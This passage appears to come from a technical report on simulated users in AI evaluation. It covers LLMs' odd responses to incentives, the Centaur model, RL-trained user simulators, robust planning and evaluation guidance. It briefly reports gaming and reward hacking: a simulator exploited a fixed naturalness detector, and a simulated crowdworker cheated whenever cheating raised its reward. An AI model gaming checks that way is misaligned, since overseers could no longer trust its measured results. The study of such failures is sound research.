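|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 24.3 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.0 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.5 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 63.6 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at the original scale. Some change with scale is defensible, because someone whose choices are partly random will choose more consistently when the stakes are higher. The effect of the persona is harder to defend, since with tiny penalties all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish.

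The models may have confused penalties with rewards. A selfish player who made this mistake would cooperate, because cooperating gives 10 instead of 6 if the other player defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player cooperates. The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged the mistake by telling players to maximise a reward. But two of the five languages alone could not produce Qwen's 91-point gap, and Han and colleagues say their data don't establish the cause.

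Other models were less sensitive to a change of units. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports no qualitative change in behaviour when the experimenters multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10. The experimenters also told each model how similar the other player was to it. When they increased only the benefit of cooperating, the models started to cooperate at lower levels of similarity, which is the expected direction.

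The two results are compatible, because Han and colleagues found the largest shifts near the small end of the scale, where many penalties are fractions. In both experiments the models played as themselves rather than imitating particular people, so the results don't directly measure errors in simulating users.

### Missing an incentive, or getting it backwards

Models sometimes do not respond to an incentive that would matter to a person. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these changes to the prompt had a detectable effect on performance.

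The models could hardly have improved on four of the tasks, where they already got at least 90% right. But they had room to improve at counting zeros, where they got only 27% right, and at sudoku, where they got 25%. A language model doesn't get tired or spend the money, so it isn't surprising that the money made no difference to its results. It would still mislead an employer who used it to predict how workers would respond to a bonus, because it would predict no effect from any bonus. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how large the real effect would have been.

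Higher stakes in the prompt also had little effect on how consistent most models' choices were in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025). Choices counted as consistent if they fit some stable set of preferences. Removing payment from the prompt lowered GPT's consistency score by only 0.004 in choices about risk. The exception was Qwen, whose choices became much less consistent when the experimenters multiplied the stakes by up to 1,000.

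A model can overreact to one part of a decision and underreact to another. *Outraged AI* (2025) compares people with four models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, when both could pay to punish an unfair division. People punished less when it cost them more, but cost generally had a weaker effect on the models. People also punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' rate of punishment jumped to a high level when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and hardly changed after that.

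The same persona can make one model more patient and another less so. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes tests of how models trade a smaller reward now against a larger one later. When asked to play a heroin user, a model with 4 billion parameters became more impulsive. Given the same persona, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family became less impulsive when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because it drew on stories of recovery. The discount rates implied by the models' choices also varied greatly from trial to trial, so a designer couldn't treat telling a model to be "patient" as equivalent to setting a high discount factor (γ).

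### Centaur under altered instructions

Centaur is a language model trained further on more than 10 million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments, which *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* describes as the largest collection of its kind. This training should help the model react as people do. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it may not use the task instructions the way people do.

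Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text given to Centaur in the four tasks it predicts best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an instruction always to answer J. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models in two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. However, its predictions were best with the original instructions, so the instructions do have some effect.

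The order to answer J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur learned to predict what people do, and the text described a person who had received this order and kept pressing other keys. Anyone predicting that person's next choice would ignore the order too. The more important problem for forecasting is that the predictions depend so heavily on past choices, and there are none made under an incentive that a designer has just introduced.

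*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) has Centaur act as a participant in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training data. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, learn after each card whether they were right, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur made substantially more errors than people did by continuing to follow the old rule after it changed.

Centaur has done better on a familiar type of problem. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts how Centaur's creators had it make its own choices in the two-step task, which separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last. Centaur reproduced the human mixture of planners, repeaters and people in between. None of these tests changed a payoff and compared Centaur's response with that of people who faced the same change.

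### Changing the reward used in training

A simulated user trained by reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to its training reward. Gul and colleagues retrained their simulated user with different rewards. They counted a conversation as natural if it got past at least one of three detectors. To be valid, a conversation also had to pass the basic checks, convey at least 80% of the brief and end properly.

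| Training reward | Natural | Ended by the simulated user | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| All terms | 71.8% | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| No term for ending | 71.0% | 32.6% | 18.1% |
| No term for naturalness | 42.0% | 56.2% | 20.7% |
| Naturalness judged by a detector that never changes | 11.3% | 73.4% | 7.8% |
| Naturalness scored from 1 to 5 by a language model | 14.0% | 80.7% | 10.5% |

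The reward for ending a conversation is worth at most 0.2 out of a possible 2.2, but without it the simulated user ended only 32.6% of conversations, down from 82.8%. As with the tie-breaker effect, even a small reward can decide whether the simulated user stops, because without it ending earns nothing, while continuing might still convey another requirement.

Using a poor measure of naturalness was worse than using none. When the detector was fixed, the simulated user settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that the detector classified as real. Gul and colleagues avoided this in their final version by retraining the detector every 25 training steps. That version is still far from human. A detector trained specifically on its conversations gave them an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 25% in the equivalent test before reinforcement learning.

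Bigger changes to the training reward can have smaller effects. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with different rewards. One reward was for matching the content of what the real user wrote, and another was for being hard to tell apart from that user. Human judges then saw a real and a simulated reply and picked the one they thought was real. In chatbot conversations, they picked the simulated reply 57% of the time after training to be indistinguishable, 50% after training to match content and 49% without reinforcement learning. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50%, 52% and 41%, and the difference between the two rewards wasn't significant.

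Developers are training user simulators with more kinds of reward. For instance, the simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) learns from a reward for specific realistic behaviours as well as from millions of human messages. Such rewards teach a simulator to resemble the users in existing conversations, but they don't show how it would respond if those users had something new to gain or lose.

### Overreacting or missing the change

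A tiny change in reward can reverse the behaviour of a reward-maximising simulated user, as it did for some of the simulated arms, while a language model playing the user may behave as before. Suppose the shop raises its fee for returning the kettle from 5.00 to 5.20. A maximiser close to its threshold would stop returning kettles. The new fee would change only one number slightly in a language model's long brief, so the model would probably write much the same messages.

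The evidence for this contrast is incomplete. The models that did not respond to offers of pay and responded too little to the cost of punishing fit it. Grok doesn't, because its cooperation rate varied by 64 points when only the units changed. Qwen 72B doesn't either, because it reacted to the subject of a question several times as strongly as people did. A more accurate summary is that language models respond to how a prompt describes an incentive, but can respond too much, too little or in the wrong direction. None of these studies tested people, a language model and a reward-maximiser on the same change. An experiment could offer all three the same purchases at several return fees and record how many they send back.

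### Reasons to use them anyway

Language models can still reproduce much of human behaviour, especially when prompted well. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, cite a project in which models replicated about 75% of 156 psychological and management experiments. In their own work, describing the experimental design in the prompt was enough to align models' behaviour with people's in a simple product-demand task. In games where players had to anticipate one another, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

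Results from consumer research are also encouraging. Models that give numerical ratings tend to bunch them too closely, but *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that a better way of eliciting ratings reproduced both the spread of people's answers and their ranking of products. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model, like people, was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than as something practical. *MALLES* (2026) reports that training on real sales records helps simulated shoppers learn how customers respond to prices.

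A language model may also include motives that a modeller would forget. Hedderich and Oulasvirta's simulated crowdworker cheated whenever cheating increased its reward, because its reward function had no term for honesty, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about honest people. Because that text may also describe famous experiments, a model's success in predicting their results is weak evidence that it can predict behaviour. For example, a model that predicts that more parents will arrive late after a day-care centre introduces a fine may only be reproducing the published result.

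Cost is the most practical argument for a simulator like the one built by Gul and colleagues, who estimate that it produces 100 valid conversations for 11 cents. The same number would cost about 205 dollars with GPT-5.6-Sol, whose conversations seldom sound natural enough to count as valid. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people do a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the agents rank the same. If a study is meant to predict how customers will respond to a new fee, the fee has to be real for some of the people doing those tasks.

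## Checking whether a prediction depends on the assumed reward

Before trying a system on people, a designer can check whether a simulated prediction holds under different assumptions about rewards. If it doesn't, the designer can work out what to measure in people.

The person who reads every evening can take up drawing, with a switch cost c of 0.5. Her discount factor γ is 0.95, and the best estimate of δ, her extra enjoyment from an evening of drawing rather than reading, is 0.01. A library is considering an assistant that would help its readers start new hobbies and reduce c to 0.3.

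### The decision and the nearest thresholds

The library should start by writing down what it will do with the prediction. Suppose it will offer the assistant unless doing so would make more than 10% of its readers give up reading. It can then ignore any error that leaves the effect on the same side of 10%. In *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024) also advise modellers to state a model's purpose, scope and measures of success in advance, so that they can't choose convenient goals afterwards.

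The next step is to find how much each assumption can vary before the reader's best action changes. She takes up drawing when its total extra enjoyment, δ/(1 − γ), exceeds the switch cost.

| Assumption | Assumed value | Draws with the assistant if | Draws without it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra enjoyment δ | 0.01 | above 0.015 | above 0.025 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 | above 0.967 | above 0.98 |
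| Switch cost c | 0.3 with, 0.5 without | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |

At the assumed values, drawing brings 0.2 of extra enjoyment in total and switching costs 0.3 with the assistant, so she would switch if the enjoyment rose by half or the cost fell by a third. She would also switch if the discount factor, γ, rose by just 0.017, because a recurring reward would then be worth 30 times its size instead of 20. Repeated fits of Gebhardt and colleagues' task-switching model to the same person gave values of γ that differed by far more than 0.017, so the library can't rule out an error of that size.

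### Different weights and different terms

Varying each weight by 10% would not change the prediction here, so the library might wrongly conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on the weights. It should try values on both sides of each threshold and add terms that the reward function lacks. The table shows what a reward-maximising reader does in six versions of the model.

| Version | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
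|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Reads | Reads |
| δ is 0.02 | Reads | Draws |
| δ is 0.03 | Draws | Draws |
| γ is 0.97 | Reads | Draws |
| The novelty of drawing is worth 0.15, once | Reads | Draws |
| The assistant's prompts take 0.01 off each evening of reading | Reads | Draws |

The library has to simulate every version both with and without the assistant. If it looked only at the results with the assistant, it would blame the assistant when the reader with a δ of 0.03 took up drawing, which that reader would have done anyway. The results without the assistant would not show the effect of the prompts, which change nothing until the assistant is present, much as the relief term had no effect on simulated residents in a comfortable room.

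The assistant changes her behaviour in four of the five alternatives to the best estimate. These alternatives were chosen to lie near the thresholds, so the result doesn't mean she has an 80% chance of changing her behaviour in reality. A modeller should list the alternatives along with the count so that readers can judge how plausible each one is.

Some versions should be dropped before anyone collects data. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend simulating a model before fitting it, to see whether its assumptions produce believable behaviour. Their example is a simulated typist that presses no keys because the penalty for mistakes is too high. If an extra term made the simulated reader change hobbies every evening, the library could reject that version for the same reason.

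### From one estimate to a spread

Readers will differ in how much they enjoy drawing. Suppose δ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Without the assistant, 23% of readers have a δ above the threshold of 0.025 and take up drawing. With it, the threshold falls to 0.015 and the share rises to 40%. The assistant therefore leads about 17% of readers to switch from reading to drawing, well above the library's limit. Applying the single estimate of 0.01 to every reader gave an effect of zero, even though 0.01 is the correct average.

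The standard deviation is an assumption too, and the effect doesn't simply grow with it:

| Standard deviation of δ | Draw without the assistant | Draw with the assistant | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.1% | 16% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 31% | 24 |
| 0.02 | 23% | 40% | 17 |
| 0.04 | 35% | 45% | 10 |

The assistant affects only readers whose δ lies between 0.015 and 0.025. Almost all readers fall below that range if δ hardly varies between them, and many fall far above or below it if δ varies greatly. The effect exceeds the library's limit at standard deviations of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and is just under it at 0.04 (9.6 points before rounding). The library can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant has some effect, but less confident about its size.

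A modeller should also say what the spread represents. If it represents differences between readers, 17% of them leave because of the assistant. If every reader has the same δ and the library just doesn't know its value, there is a 17% chance that the assistant draws everyone away and an 83% chance that it changes nothing. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a library might accept one of these risks but not the other.

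### What to measure in people

Perhaps 23% of readers take up drawing because readers differ, or perhaps because they all have a δ of 0.01 and choose noisily. With β at about 4.1, noisy choice also predicts that 23% switch without the assistant and 40% with it. If the assistant makes its offer once, the library doesn't need to know which model is right, because both predict an effect above 10%.

The reason some readers decline matters if the assistant repeats the offer every month. If readers differ but choose reliably, those who declined once will decline again, and the share who draw will stay at 40%. If they choose noisily and treat each offer separately, 92% will have switched after five offers.

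The most informative experiment is therefore to repeat the offer to people who have declined it. The model with differences predicts that none will accept, while the model with noise predicts that 40% will. Ten people would almost be enough to distinguish the two, since under the noise model the chance of all ten declining is below 1%. Real readers probably differ from each other and also make noisy choices, so the share who accept would help to estimate the size of each effect.

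Designers can find such experiments by simulating several candidate experiments with each remaining model and picking the one where the models' predictions differ most. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends simulation for a similar purpose, to turn a model into precise predictions that data could contradict.

Simulation can also show that an experiment can't identify the parameters it is meant to estimate. In a parameter recovery check, a modeller generates data from known parameters, fits the model to those data and checks whether the fit recovers them. Suppose the library planned to estimate the mean and standard deviation of δ only by counting how many readers switch at a cost of 0.5. The true values imply that 23% switch, but so do a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.033 and a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0067. The first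 of these alternatives predicts that 33% of readers will draw once the assistant arrives, and the second predicts 77%. Counting how many readers switch at a second cost as well would distinguish between them.

### Can the model predict a change?

A model can pass a recovery check and still lack an important term. *An agent-based model of behaviour change calibrated to reversal learning data* (Delos Reyes, Lyons Keenan and Zachreson, 2024) fits a model to data from guppies choosing between two discs, one of which hid food. After 30 trials, the experimenters moved the food to the other disc. The model has two parameters, one for how long memory lasts and one for how decisively the animal acts on it, and the data narrowed both to a small range. The fitted model reproduced the drop in correct choices from about 90% to 10% after the move, and the recovery to about 80%.

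In another experiment, the researchers moved the food ten times, and the guppies eventually did worse, reaching only about 70% after the last move. The model couldn't reproduce this until the researchers added a third parameter, which makes the animal 12% less decisive after each move. They speculate that people's declining adherence to precautions late in the COVID-19 pandemic was similar, but they tested the model only on fish.

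A better test for design is to change the system and compare the model's new prediction with what people do. Chandramouli and colleagues describe a simulated touchscreen typist that trained on 28 keyboards and was then tested on 10 others. They also compared it with people using autocorrect:

| One-finger typing | People | Simulated typist |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute, main data set | 27.2 | 28.9 |
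| Words per minute, with autocorrect | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| Backspaces per sentence, main data set | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Backspaces per sentence, with autocorrect | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Chandramouli and colleagues consider the model's performance comparable to people's, and the typing speeds are close. The model is less accurate about how typing changes with autocorrect. With autocorrect, people typed 4 words per minute faster and used the backspace key slightly less, while the simulated typist typed only 2 words per minute faster and used backspace more. This comparison is rough, because the human figures may come from different groups of typists. But a designer deciding whether to add autocorrect needs to predict the change, so the model should be scored on that as well.

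Chandramouli and colleagues also acknowledge that models of this kind mostly leave out how people adapt to a new system. A simulation with and without the library's assistant compares two readers who have each fully adapted to their situation. It doesn't show how long a real reader would take to adapt, or what she would do in the meantime.

### Designing for the average or for the worst case

The library may have to decide before it can run any experiment. It could choose the design with the best average result across the plausible models, or the one with the best worst-case result.

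Planners who want protection against the worst result can use a robust Markov decision process, which replaces the usual single set of probabilities for what follows each action with a collection of them, called an ambiguity set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable member of this set. When an AI system is the planner, the user is part of its environment, so uncertainty about the user's rewards becomes uncertainty about what follows each of the system's actions.

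Suppose all readers share one unknown δ, with the same mean of 0.01 and standard deviation of 0.02. The library values a useful assistant at 10 and losing its readers to the assistant at −20. It has the option of offering the assistant only to readers who ask for it.

| Design | Readers stay either way (60%) | Readers leave because of the assistant (17%) | Readers leave anyway (23%) | Average | Worst |
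|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer it to everyone | 10 | −20 | 0 | 2.6 | −20 |
| Offer it to those who ask | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2.1 | −2 |
| Don't offer it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Offering the assistant to everyone is best on average, and not offering it is best in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) takes a middle course by maximising the average result under the least favourable probabilities the planner considers possible. Suppose the library thinks the 17% could be anything from 10% to 40%, with the 23% fixed. At 40%, the averages are −4.3 for offering it to everyone, 0.7 for offering it to those who ask and 0 for not offering it, so the middle course is to offer it to those who ask.

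Offering the assistant to those who ask seems the sensible choice with these payoffs, since it gives up only 0.5 on average and reduces the worst loss from 20 to 2. It would also be better on average if the chance that readers leave because of the assistant were 20% instead of 17%, so the argument for offering it to everyone is fragile.

The table contains the library's payoffs, not the readers'. A reader with a δ of 0.02 is slightly better off drawing once the assistant has made switching easier, so the library's worst case is a small gain for her. A designer who describes a worst case should therefore say whose payoffs it is based on.

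### Missing models, excessive caution and cost

Worst-case planning protects only against the models included in the planner's set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the robust value as a lower bound on the true value, but this holds only if the set contains the true model. A planner who simulated only parents with fixed rewards and beliefs would not have predicted the rise in late pick-ups that followed the day-care fine in Haifa, even in the worst case.

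Adding new terms as well as new weights makes this less likely, but no list of models is complete. The library can at least watch for results that none of its models predicted. With standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.04, the models predict that 16% to 45% of readers will draw once they have the assistant. If 60% of the first few hundred did so, the library would know that the models were missing something. This warning comes only after people have used the assistant, so a small first group is better than a full launch.

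Worst-case designs can also be too cautious to be useful. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, describe the solutions from existing methods as "impractically conservative". This is partly because finding the worst case, even for a fixed policy, is NP-hard for ambiguity sets in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. Researchers therefore often let the worst case vary independently for each situation and action. The library could then end up guarding against a reader who loves drawing on Mondays and hates it on Tuesdays, even though no such reader exists.

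A short list of simulated people, each with consistent rewards, avoids this problem, and the library can find the worst case by running them all. Russel and Petrik address it by using prior beliefs about which models are plausible, which gives less cautious plans with the same guarantee. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) lets the planner choose a level of caution between trusting the estimated probabilities completely and guarding against every possible distribution.

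The last objection is the computing time required. If each training run took 12 to 72 hours, as for the simulated arms, training twenty versions of a reward function, each once with and once without a system, would take one machine 20 to 120 days. Repeating runs to detect failures of learning would multiply that time.

A modeller can avoid much of this work. Changes within the safe margin can't alter the best policy, and the modeller can use simple arithmetic, as in the reader example, to find which larger changes are worth simulating. They can also train one policy for many people. The simulated typist learned this way, with keyboards and values for vision, finger control and memory drawn at random during training. The same approach should work for reward weights if the policy receives them as inputs, though a policy trained on many weights may be less accurate close to a threshold, where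 accuracy matters most.

### Evidence from language-model users

A language model that plays the reader has no δ to vary, so an assessor has to rely more on comparisons with people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that a good match in one setting doesn't justify replacing people in another. They cite the replication of 156 psychological and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Some models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence of a real one.

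High accuracy on individual answers isn't enough either. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to whatever the researcher is comparing. For example, if a simulated reader is slightly too keen on drawing, but only when the prompt mentions the assistant, its answers would be right most of the time and still exaggerate the assistant's effect.

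Hullman and colleagues prefer to correct simulated answers with human data. In the simplest version,

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{simulated share} + (\text{human share} - \text{simulated share for the same cases})$$

Suppose 55% of 10,000 simulated readers switch. In 200 cases that real readers also faced, the simulation predicts that 50% switch, but only 35% do. Subtracting this 15-point error gives a corrected estimate of 40%. The correction removes bias on average, but so far it has done little to reduce the amount of human data needed. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. The real readers must have used the assistant, because data from people without it can't reveal errors in predicting its effect.

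Comparing simulations with and without a system is also harder with a language model. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that such a comparison can be confounded, meaning that the two simulations differ in something besides the system. For example, adding an assistant to the prompt may lead the model to simulate a younger or more restless reader. A reward-maximising reader doesn't have this problem, because her reward function changes only if the modeller edits it.

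Official guidance on AI evaluation is new, and most of it concerns tests without users. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It tells evaluators to decide first what they are measuring, to make test conditions resemble real use, and to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The last rule would suit simulated users equally well. The document also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate that their results are sound, reproducible and applicable outside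 the test.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is more relevant to simulated users. It recommends varying the personas in a test and comparing artificial test data with real users' logs. Such comparisons need error bars. In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) compared simulated complaints about apps with public reviews and support messages, and found the best measure of agreement was unstable when he resampled the data.

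*Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma and Ren, 2026) proposes that developers keep a record of each simulated choice that an auditor can check against the intended persona. This would help catch a simulated reader who acts out of character, but it wouldn't reveal that a different, equally plausible character would have given up reading. Varied personas could also miss this if all of them were equally fond of drawing, and logs from before the assistant existed can't show which readers it would lead to give up reading. An assessor could ask the developer which other assumptions about users' wants it tried, and what the simulation predicted under each.
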